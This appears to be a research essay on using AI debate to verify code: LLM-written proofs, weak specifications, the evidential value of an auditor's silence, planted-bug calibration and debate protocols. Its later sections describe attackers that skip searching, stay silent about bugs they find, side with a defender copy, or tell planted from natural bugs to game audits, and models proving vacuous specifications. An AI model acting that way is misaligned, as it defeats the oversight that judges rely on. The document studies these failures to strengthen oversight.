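The benchmark appeared in May 2026. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems that they derived from its problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. Having the small model GPT-6 Luna try every theorem first, and using Opus only for the failures, reduced the total to $643.

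Part of the improvement came from feedback. Opus could run Lean any number of times and revise its proofs, whereas GPT-5.5 had only one try. When Xie and colleagues let GPT-5.5 repair its proofs on a sample of 200 problems, its success rate rose from 14.5% after one round to 48.5% after ten. But the newer model is also clearly better. With the benchmark's original verifier and up to ten attempts, Opus 5.5 proved 49 of the 50 programs with the longest published proofs.

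One of the programs reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer. If the number is negative, the code first negates it, so the smallest integer could cause an overflow, as in the absolute-value function. The programmer prevented this by making the first line return 0 for that input. Without that line, the theorem would be false, because the translation into Lean treats an overflow as a failure.

The median program in the benchmark is only 33 lines long, and the specifications were written before the models began. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well the results carry over to their customers' code, where someone first has to write the specification.

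### Proving too little

Wayne's warning that a proof shows conformance to a specification, and not correctness, matters more as proofs become cheap. The specification of the absolute-value function has two guarantees, and a defender that leaves one out can prove a wrong program:

| Specification | Wrong program that has a valid proof |
|---|---|
| Only "the result is at least 0" | One that always returns 0 |
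| Only "the result is x or −x" | The original faulty function |
| Both guarantees, assuming x > 0 and x < 0 | Any program |
| Both guarantees, for every 32-bit integer | None |

The original function satisfies "the result is x or −x" because it returns the smallest integer unchanged. If the assumptions contradict each other, no input is allowed, so there is none on which a program could fail.

Models do write specifications like these. For a VeriContest problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program and proved only that the result has two elements. The verifier accepted it, and the program passed every test, so neither check showed how little the model had proved.

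Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found this on a large scale. They rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of simple Python tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no `ensures` clause, so Dafny checked properties such as termination but proved nothing general about their answers. The example in the prompt also had no `ensures` clause, which may be why the model left it out.

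Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires an `ensures` clause that refers to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of the fully verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications, faulty tests or errors in the translation to Rust may explain these failures. The full set of VeriContest checks gives more direct evidence about weak specifications because it also examines the specification itself. Of 1,316 programs that had a proof and passed the VeriContest tests, only 535 (41%) passed the full set.

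Xie and colleagues find weak guarantees by turning each one into a program and running it on wrong outputs, which it should reject. They found 60 incomplete specifications in their own benchmark this way, after human experts had already reviewed them. One specification accepted −9 and −8 as positions in a list.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a tool that tests for contradictory assumptions by replacing a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and trying the same proof again. If the proof still works, the assumptions are probably contradictory. The tool was prompted by a formal statement that had passed a check for faithfulness to the original even though its assumptions could not all be true.

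People make such mistakes too, and they also occur outside code. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked about 10,000 formal mathematics problems, counting several versions of the same benchmarks, and found 398 defects that a computer could confirm, such as false theorems and contradictory assumptions. Some mistakes come from Lean's conventions. For example, Lean calculates 2 − 3 as 0 when using natural numbers, so a formula that looks right may mean something else.

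### The dispute over the specification

If the proof checker works, a valid proof shows that the program meets its formal specification, but the debaters can still disagree about whether the specification is right. The attacker again needs only one example, an input-output pair that the specification accepts but shouldn't. Against "the result is at least 0", the input 5 with the output 0 is enough. Against "the result is x or −x", the attacker has to think of the smallest integer, which is as hard as it was in the original debate.

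To judge such an example, someone has to compare it with what people wanted, which is usually described in ordinary language. The defender would have to show that no such example exists, and there is no formal standard to prove this against. A second formal specification could be used, but it might contain the same mistake.

The judge can at least keep the defender from choosing a convenient specification. In Necula's scheme, the receiver of the code sets the policy, and a debate could likewise set the formal specification before the defender writes its proof. The judge would still have to read that specification carefully, which may be nearly as much work as reading the program. The median VeriContest problem has 26 lines of specification for its 33 lines of code. The judge can leave the proof, which has a median of 94 lines, to the checker.

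## What should the judge conclude when the attacker finds nothing?

Many debates about code will end with neither a counterexample nor a proof. The judge then knows only that the attacker was supposed to look for a bug and reported none. How strongly this suggests that the code has no bugs depends on how often the attacker flags programs that have bugs and how often it flags programs that don't.

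### A formula for silence

Let p be the probability, before the debate, that the program has a defect. The judge might estimate it from the defender's record on similar tasks. Let d be the attacker's detection rate, the share of defective programs it flags, and let f be its false alarm rate, the share of correct programs it flags. A program that gets no flag is either

- defective and missed, with probability p(1 − d), or
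- correct and left alone, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f).

To get the probability of a defect, divide the first number by the sum of the two:

P(defect | no flag) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

When the attacker finds nothing, the judge should multiply the odds of a defect by (1 − d)/(1 − f), where d is the probability that the attacker flags a defective program and f is the probability that it flags a correct one. If the two probabilities are equal, this factor is 1 and the attacker's silence is no evidence either way. If the judge counts only counterexamples that it has run and checked against the specification, f is practically zero and the factor is 1 − d.

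In the second debate about the absolute-value function, the attacker tried a few thousand random integers and missed the one that fails. An attacker like that would find the bug about once in a million debates, so its finding nothing barely changes the judge's estimate of whether the function has the bug. If an attacker that always tries the smallest integer found nothing, the judge could rule this bug out, because that attacker would find it every time.

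### What one auditor's silence was worth

Dong's audit of short Python functions, which produced so many false alarms, provides real values for d and f. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 programming problems. Of the solutions that passed the visible tests, 110 failed the hidden tests and 910 passed them. Dong drew 150 of those 910 at random. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each program eight times along with its task and visible tests. Dong counted a program as flagged if, in any of the eight readings, the auditor reported a problem serious enough to block it.

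A single reading flagged 10.7% of the defective programs. All eight together flagged 30.0% of the defective programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. With samples of this size, the true rates could plausibly be from 20% to 41% for defective programs and from 10% to 22% for correct ones. The eighth reading still added almost two percentage points to the detection rate, so further readings would have caught more defective programs and produced more false alarms.

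Suppose the judge starts at 50%. After silence, the probability of a defect is:

0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.84) ≈ 45%

If the judge starts with a 50% probability that the program is defective, a flag that nobody has confirmed by running the program raises it to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.16), or about 65%. But 50% is too high for this benchmark, where only 10.8% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were defective. Starting from 10.8%, the probability falls to 9.2% if the attacker finds nothing and rises to 18% after an unconfirmed flag, so more than four in five flagged programs would be correct.

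Adding one sentence to the auditor's instructions, telling it to find what the visible tests do not cover, raised both the detection rate and the false alarm rate considerably. In single readings, the auditor flagged 25 of 56 defective programs instead of 10, and seven more of 56 correct programs than before. Over eight readings of the full sample, the detection rate rose to 60.9% and the false alarm rate to 36.7%. At these rates, a 50% prior probability of a defect falls to 38% if the auditor flags nothing and rises only to 62% if it flags the program. When Dong had the programs revised after the audit, those audited with the extra sentence passed the hidden tests slightly more often, but the difference could be due to chance.

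What counts as a flag also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported a blocking problem in 4 of the 110 defective programs and 5 of the 150 correct ones, so if only blocking problems counted, its silence would be worthless as evidence that a program is correct. Counting every problem it mentioned, however minor, gives a detection rate of 59.1% and a false alarm rate of 34.0%.

### Defects that the task description did not settle

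The auditors may have been right not to flag some of the defective programs. Across twenty readings, three models never flagged 57 of the 110. Two models later rated these 57 cases and agreed that in 44 of them the task description did not determine the output that the hidden tests expected. An attacker in a debate would have had no clause in the description to quote against such a program.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because Dong arrived at it after the main experiment. An earlier classification attributed 46 of the 57 to edge cases that the visible tests didn't cover. One of the two raters was the AI agent that ran the study. A third model, given a slightly different question, labeled 38 of the 57 undetermined, but it gave conflicting answers on 4 of 11 cases it was given twice.

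Vague descriptions did not make defects impossible to notice, either. Over forty readings with six different auditor set-ups, 43 of the 68 defects that both raters considered undetermined were flagged at least once, as were 35 of the other 42.

The study is also limited to short functions written by a single model, from benchmarks old enough that the auditors may have memorised them. All the defects had survived the visible tests, so an auditor would probably catch a larger share of ordinary bugs. Passing a hidden test suite doesn't guarantee correctness, so some of the false alarms may have been real bugs. No human rated anything, and the model that reviewed the reports was one of the auditors. Claude designed, ran and wrote up the study under Dong's direction.

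### What a strong attacker would add

If the attacker caught 95% of defective programs and still flagged 16% of correct ones, its silence would lower the probability of a defect from 50% to about 6%, or from the benchmark's 10.8% to 0.7%. Some models already catch that large a share of bugs on easier material. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review 114 circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. Each design came in a correct and a buggy version, and a model saw one version at a time. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs.

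The models differed mainly in how much correct code they rejected, which ranged from 2% to 59%. GPT-4.1 rejected 67 of the 114 correct designs, so a rejection from it is weak evidence of a bug. But it missed only two bugs, so when it finds none, that is strong evidence that the design is correct.

The table starts from a 50% prior in every row:

| Attacker | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance of a defect after silence | After a flag |
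|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Python | 30.0% | 16.0% | 45% | 65% |
| The same, with the extra sentence | 60.9% | 36.7% | 38% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Python, blocking problems only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 50% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Python, any problem | 59.1% | 34.0% | 38% | 63% |
| Hypothetical strong attacker | 95% | 16% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, circuits | 96.5% | 1.8% | 3% | 98% |
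| GPT-4.1, circuits | 98.2% | 58.8% | 4% | 63% |

The gap between the Python and circuit results probably comes more from the bugs than from the models. Mahmud's buggy designs had all failed the tests that came with them, and an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote most of them. Dong's defective programs had passed their visible tests. A defender in a debate will normally have fixed whatever the available tests reveal, so Dong's low rates are the better guide to debates.

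### Measuring the detection rate with planted bugs

A judge can measure d and f for a particular attacker by planting bugs:

1. Collect programs that are almost certainly correct, for example because they have proofs, from the same kind of task as the real debates.
2. Put one bug into half of them and record an input that exposes it.
3. Mix them in with real debates, so that the attacker can't tell which are which.
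4. Count how many of the planted bugs the attacker finds and how many of the untouched programs it flags.

Mutation testing grades a test suite in much the same way. About 60 planted bugs can be enough to test an attacker. If it finds them all, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that its detection rate is at least 95%.

People have planted bugs in programs since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones remain. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, worked out the statistics for one way of doing this. Suppose testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs and also six real ones. If they find real bugs at the same rate as planted ones, there were eight real bugs in all, so two remain. But if they find no real bugs, the method estimates that there were none, even if they found few of the planted ones. When an attacker finds no bug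 in the code being debated, the judge should instead put the rate at which it finds planted bugs into the formula.

The method assumes that planted bugs are as hard to find as real ones, and they usually aren't. Dong also planted bugs, and the auditor flagged 90 of the 92 programs that contained them, along with 11 of the 92 originals. A judge using those rates would conclude that a 50% prior probability of a bug falls to about 2% when the auditor flags nothing. With the rates for naturally occurring defects, it falls only to 45%. The planted and natural bugs came from different problems, though, which may explain part of the gap.

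Mahmud's comparison is cleaner because it uses the same 42 designs for real and planted bugs. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a model's own mistake is in code that the model generated to look right. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) compared eight fuzzers on 16 programs and found that they also detect planted bugs faster than real ones.

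Trying to make the planted bugs harder may not help. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) planted false claims at three levels of difficulty to test a model that was scoring code reviews. The model caught all of them, so the results don't show how it would handle a claim that was really hard to check.

A judge who doesn't test the attacker on untouched programs learns its detection rate d but not its false alarm rate f. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) tested four models on simulated trading results with planted flaws. Three of them caught every flaw, but their false alarm rates differed by up to 79 percentage points. The untouched programs also have to be free of bugs, or the judge will count correct reports as false alarms. In a separate study of scientific results, Dong read all 12 of the auditor's flags on supposedly clean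 items and found that eight were right, because the set-up contained mistakes.

Real bugs that somebody has since fixed make a more realistic test, as long as the attacker didn't see the fixes in training. But no collection of ordinary bugs represents flaws that a defender chose because the attacker would miss them. Suppose the defender has a copy of an attacker that catches 95% of defective programs. The defender can write defective programs until the copy fails to flag one, which takes about 20 attempts on average, and submit that one. If the attacker always gives the same answer for the same program, it will catch none of the programs the defender submits this way.

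### Eight readings are not eight attackers

Asking a weak attacker repeatedly helps less than a judge might hope. If Dong's eight readings had been independent, with a 10.7% chance of a flag each time, they would have caught 1 − 0.893⁸, or 60%, of the defective programs. They caught half that, because the auditor flagged some defects repeatedly and never flagged others. Mahmud asked three models for five answers on each design. All five agreed in 93 to 94% of cases, and taking the majority made the verdicts no more accurate.

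Adding different models helps little. Dong's twenty readings by three models flagged 48.2% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. At those rates, a judge who starts with a 50% probability that a program is defective should lower it to 45% if the readings don't flag the program, the same as after eight readings by GPT-5.6 Terra alone.

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right about 92% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

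n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three, ρ was 0.56, which makes them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to 2.2 when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The formula describes how much the average of the votes varies, so a judge can't treat nine silent attackers as exactly 2.2 independent ones. But it does show that unanimous silence is much weaker evidence than it would be from the same number of independent attackers.

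It isn't clear how much it helps to choose models from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, while Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation across companies as within one.

The evidence on reviewing is similarly uncertain. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written, according to the run logs, by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. Song also couldn't verify most of the records of the same-model reviews.

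The attacker may also share the defender's blind spots. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile experiment with AI agents in place of students. At least two of the 48 programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. An attacker that misreads such a passage the same way as the defender will expect the wrong output and see nothing to report. The judge should therefore measure d on bugs that the defender's own model has made.

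### Attackers that don't look or don't tell

The detection rate in the formula is the rate at which the attacker reports bugs in real debates, which can be lower than the rate at which it could find them. If an attacker finds 95% of bugs when it searches but searches in only 80% of debates, its detection rate is 76%.

If the attacker is penalised for the computing time it uses, searching is worthwhile only when the expected reward outweighs the penalty. If finding a bug earns a reward R, the expected reward is p × d × R. As defenders improve, p falls, until the attacker does better by conceding at once. Defenders can then become careless without anyone noticing. Planted bugs help here as well, because they give the attacker something to find. The idea came partly from an air-defence system that used the same method to keep radar operators alert. But the attacker must not be able to tell planted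 bugs from natural ones. In Dong's study, a model could do so with 97% accuracy on the programs it was willing to classify, and an attacker with that ability could reserve its effort for programs with planted bugs.

An attacker may also find a bug and keep quiet. It might expect a penalty if the judge rejects the claim, or, as a copy of the defender, it might share the defender's interest in getting the program accepted. If the rules let the attacker agree with the program's author, it may even endorse wrong code. The judge can ask for a list of the inputs the attacker tried and rerun them, which shows that the attacker made some effort. But an attacker that wants to hide a bug will leave the input that triggers it off the list.

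### Accept, reject or abstain

The judge still has to decide what to do with a program that nobody has refuted or proved correct. Suppose accepting a defective program causes a loss of A, rejecting a correct one causes a loss of R, and the probability of a defect after the debate is P. Accepting has the lower expected loss if P × A is less than (1 − P) × R. When P is 45%, that holds only if A is less than 1.2 times R. When P is 5.6%, as with the strong attacker, A can be almost 17 times R. If the judge can pass the program to a person instead, it should do so when the value of the person's time is less than both expected losses.

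Here is how several rules would treat the 1,020 programs that passed Dong's visible tests, using the rates for GPT-5.6 Terra:

| Rule | Defective programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Programs left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if silent, reject if flagged | 77 | 146 | 0 |
| Accept if silent, ask a person if flagged | 77 | 0 | 179 |
| Reject everything without a proof, if no proofs exist | 0 | 910 | 0 |
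| Ask a person if silent, reject if flagged | 0 | 146 | 841 |

Accepting every program without a debate would let through 110 defective ones, so this attacker stops fewer than a third of them.

Optimistic rollups, which process transactions outside the main Ethereum blockchain to reduce its load, accept claims that nobody challenges, with real money at stake. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) explains that one party posts a claim about the result and others have roughly seven days to challenge it. According to Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, a challenger has to put up a stake, loses it if the challenge is wrong, and receives part of the other party's stake if it is right. Landis argues that these incentives still don't get people to check as the system expects. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that the scheme needs at least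 one honest and diligent checker, and proposes random tests of attention, which serve the same purpose as planted bugs. A checker can expose a false claim by repeating a known computation, whereas an attacker in a debate about code has to search for an input that exposes a bug. A week without a challenge is therefore better evidence for a rollup's claim than for a program's correctness.

Rejecting all code that lacks a certificate makes sense if a wrong acceptance would do serious harm and proofs are easy to produce, as they now are for short programs with a given specification. For most other software, the judge would have to reject nearly everything.

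Abstaining is useful only if someone has time to review the case. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools that detect invented citations, recommends choosing a tool according to how common the fakes are, how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and how much time human reviewers have. If only 2% of citations are fake, even the best tool's alarms are right only about 16% of the time, and raising the false alarm rate by a few percentage points can make a tool unusable.

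Models can't be relied on to abstain on their own. Mahmud's reviewers were allowed to, but the published rates imply that they did so at most once in 2,736 answers. The judge should therefore set the threshold for P before the debate and have ordinary code apply it.

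## Can the rules of debate make up for bugs that nobody finds?

If the attacker always found a bug when there was one, the judge wouldn't need detection rates or thresholds. The first theorem about AI debate assumes such an attacker. Later protocols let an honest debater win with limited computing power, and some let it win without knowing where its opponent's mistake is, but they work only for certain kinds of claim.

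### What a perfect attacker would prove

Irving and colleagues proved their theorem about perfect players for a judge that is a polynomial-time algorithm instead of a person. This means the number of steps the judge takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. If both play perfectly, debate gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

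The class is this large because extra moves let a debate handle harder questions. A judge without debaters can answer only questions that a fast algorithm can solve. If one debater supplies an answer for the judge to check, the judge can also answer questions in NP. With two debaters, the defender wins if there is a statement x that survives every reply y. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every", and a polynomial number of moves lets the judge answer questions in PSPACE.

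"No input fails" is a coNP claim, and a debate about it needs only one move. The attacker names an input, and the judge runs the program on it. A perfect attacker names a failing input if one exists, so the judge can safely accept the program when the attacker names none.

The judge only has to run the program once, but the attacker may have to try every input. For a program that takes two 32-bit numbers, that search would take 585 years at a billion runs a second, yet it counts as one move in the theorem. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

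One of their examples is a debate about how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. The defender states the total and the number in the lower half of the range, which also fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the attacker picks a half to dispute. They repeat this on that half until a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

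Two debaters could play the same game with failing inputs. The defender says that the absolute-value function fails on no input in either half of its input range, and the attacker chooses a half. After 32 choices one number remains, and the judge runs the function on it. An attacker that knows the function fails on −2,147,483,648 wins easily, while one that chooses halves at random reaches that number about once in 4.3 billion debates. The halving saves the judge from checking the other inputs, but it doesn't help the attacker find the failing one.

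### Cross-examination

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. They describe a computation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each turn two bits into one. The debaters then use a method called cross-examination:

1. The defender writes down the output of every gate.
2. The attacker either accepts the result or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
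3. The judge reads the number of that gate, then its claimed output and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit together.

If every gate's output followed from its inputs, the final result would be right, so a computation with a wrong result must contain a wrong gate. The attacker can find it by redoing the computation. The judge reads log₂(size) bits to identify the gate, plus three more. That makes 23 bits for a computation with about a million gates and 33 bits for one with about a billion.

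Suppose the defender claims that the absolute-value function returns a positive number for −2,147,483,648. To negate the number, the machine flips all the bits and adds one. In the leftmost position, the flipped bit is 0 and the carry is 1, so the result must be 1, which makes the number negative. To get a positive number, the defender has to write a 0 there or make a false entry somewhere earlier. If it writes the 0, the attacker points to that position, and the judge reads the flipped bit, the carry and the result and sees that 0 plus 1 does not equal 0.

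*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of cross-examination about a pull request, a proposed change to a program. The attacker claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the run step by step, and the attacker disputes one step, a call to a library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the production system uses a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version. A judge with a computer could run this function instead. Cross-examination is more useful when the run would take too long, or when some steps need human judgement.

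The attacker in this example already had the input when the debate began. Cross-examination settles what happens on one run, but it doesn't find the run that fails.

In principle, the debaters could treat the whole search as one computation that runs the program on every input and checks every output. If one run of the absolute-value function takes about a thousand gates, the full computation has about 2⁴² gates, and the judge reads 45 bits. But the defender has to write down 4.4 trillion values, and the attacker has to check them. For a similar function of two 32-bit numbers, the judge would read 77 bits and the defender would have to write down about 19 sextillion values.

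Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem has the same limitation. It shows that the judge can decide any question in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. (The exact class is slightly larger, because the rules may also include a short hint for each question length.) The theorem counts only what the judge reads and assumes all-powerful debaters.

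### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. Under its rules, the honest debater needs little more computing than running the disputed computation once takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is.

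The rules again rely on cross-examination, but a step can now be a question for a person, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The defender predicts how a person would answer each question, and the judge asks a real person only about the step that the attacker disputes. The debaters can also question separate copies of each other that haven't seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder to lie consistently.

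People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the judge has to ask more often. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of how sensitive the outcome is to small changes in the answers.

The defender may also propose its own solution, as long as it writes out the whole argument for it in steps that a person could check. The attacker can then find a mistake by going through all the steps. In the debate about the absolute-value function, for example, the defender would have to justify the step "−x is positive" for every negative 32-bit integer, and the attacker would find the gap there.

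The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues describes what this would mean for a pull request. The defender would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If it can write this as a formal proof, the judge can use a proof checker instead of an attacker. Doubly-efficient debate helps when the argument is complete but some of its steps need human judgement. It doesn't help a defender that has only a list of passing tests.

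### Mistakes that neither side can locate

A defender can avoid writing out a long argument by splitting its claim into a few smaller ones, letting the attacker choose one, and splitting only that one further. The debate then follows a single path through the argument. But the attacker has to know which of the smaller claims is false.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debates of this kind on physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. They found remedies for evasive answers, ambiguous wording and several other problems. But a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal mistake that was very hard to locate. Both debaters could know that the conclusion was wrong without knowing which step contained the mistake. The honest debater could then say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem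 of obfuscated arguments.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false, but if it could reliably say which, it could factor the number. They doubt that this particular argument would fool a judge, since it looks so different from an honest one.

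They also give a general recipe for defending a false statement F. The debater chooses any statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater then splits both claims again in a similar way. Each round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one of them false. After ten rounds, an attacker who picks a claim at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the false one.

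Honest arguments can look much the same. Two honest arguments from the physics problems each had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater on it.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where they are, and its author probably doesn't know either. The halving game with the absolute-value function has the same structure, with one false claim among 4.3 billion.

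Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument has to be short, or so robust that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. This reduces the power of debate from the complexity class PSPACE to MA, a version of NP in which the judge may use randomness to check a written proof.

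*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way to expose a defender that claims to know more than it does. The attacker invents a similar problem to which it secretly has the answer and gives it to a fresh copy of the defender. For factoring, the attacker can do this by multiplying two primes. If the copy says the product has no factors, the attacker reveals them and wins. This doesn't work for some hard problems, such as certain puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, because even the person who sets the puzzle can't make one with a known solution.

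In a debate about code, the attacker could plant a bug in a similar function and ask a fresh copy of the defender whether that function is correct. This test works only if the copy can't distinguish planted bugs from natural ones, and in Dong's study a model could usually tell them apart.

### Giving probabilities instead of naming the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their 2025 protocol, called prover-estimator debate, for cases in which neither side can locate the mistake. The attacker no longer has to say which claim is false. It estimates probabilities, and the defender has to find fault with them:

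1. The defender splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The attacker gives a probability for every combination of true and false among them, which also determines how likely each one is to be true.
3. The defender chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether the attacker's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

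The defender earns points if the attacker's new probabilities differ from its previous estimate in the direction the defender predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, a person's answer replaces the new probabilities. Later rounds are worth more points.

Suppose a defender splits a false claim into 1,000 smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The attacker can say that one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each claim then has a 99.9% chance of being true. The defender can do no better than guess. It will almost always choose a true claim, for which the attacker's estimate is only 0.1 percentage points too low, so it earns next to nothing. (In practice the defender would have to split its claim into far fewer parts, because the theorem's limit on the attacker's computing work grows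 about eightfold with each additional part.)

Now suppose that all 1,000 claims are true. A dishonest attacker can give exactly the same probabilities and so deny a true conclusion, although its estimate for each claim is off by only 0.1 percentage points. The honest defender also earns almost nothing.

The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest defender only if its argument is stable. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the overall answer has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong when each smaller answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If 1,000 claims all have to be true, a 0.1% chance of error in each can make the overall answer certain to be wrong, so ρ is 1,000.

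With d rounds of splitting, an honest defender can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With one round, that is 1/16 if ρ is 4 and 1/1,000,000 if ρ is 1,000. An honest attacker can keep the average payoff for false claims low, whether or not the argument is stable. But if a true claim has no stable argument, its defender also loses.

These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so they concern training more than the verdict on a particular program. The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error and became co-authors of the revised paper, which appeared in July 2026.

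### What stability rules out

Beth Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. Barnes pointed out that the definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right, and that the protocol didn't solve the original examples. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but ρ is then as large as the number of steps, and the honest defender's guaranteed payoff is tiny.

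Irving agreed that the paper leaves open how serious the problem is in practice. Another reader asked what happens if the defender knows where the flaw is and the attacker doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two models with similar abilities and knowledge. The protocol therefore offers no protection against a stronger model that knowingly puts a bug where the attacker won't look.

For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the defender supply good test coverage. The attacker may doubt any single test, but together the tests can still make it likely that the code behaves as desired. This argument is stable because it still holds if a few tests are discounted, but it supports only the claim that the program usually works.

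Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that a stable argument exists whenever a claim has enough independent pieces of evidence. They leave open whether a judge can tell if the evidence is independent. The independence of tests is often doubtful, since tests written by the same programmer or model tend to miss the same cases.

### Measuring how easily a claim could fail

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The attacker either shows that the defender's argument depends too heavily on small errors or chooses one part of the argument to examine further. It doesn't estimate any probabilities.

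The protocol uses a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Suppose the defender has split its claim into q smaller claims and answered "true" or "false" for each. A group of these answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would change the overall answer. Now give each smaller claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight:

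minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, where the tᵢ in every sensitive block add up to at least 1

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that is true if most of the published studies support it. Suppose there are 300 studies and the defender says that 200 of them support the claim. The claim fails only if at least 50 of those 200 answers are wrong. Each of the 200 studies therefore gets a weight of 1/50, and the total is 4. If the claim is false, an attacker that picks one of the 200 at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a wrong answer.

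Things are very different when n claims all have to be true. If the defender says they all are, one wrong answer is enough to change the result, so every claim is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, for a total of n. A bare majority is almost as bad. If the defender says that 50 of 99 studies support its claim, an error about any one of the 50 would change the result, so the sensitivity is 50.

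The debate then goes as follows:

1. The defender splits its claim and answers every smaller claim. If its answers don't imply the overall claim, it loses.
2. The attacker calculates the sensitivity. If it is above ρ, a limit fixed before the debate, the defender loses.
3. Otherwise the attacker draws one smaller claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim. The defender wins if its answer agrees with the person's.

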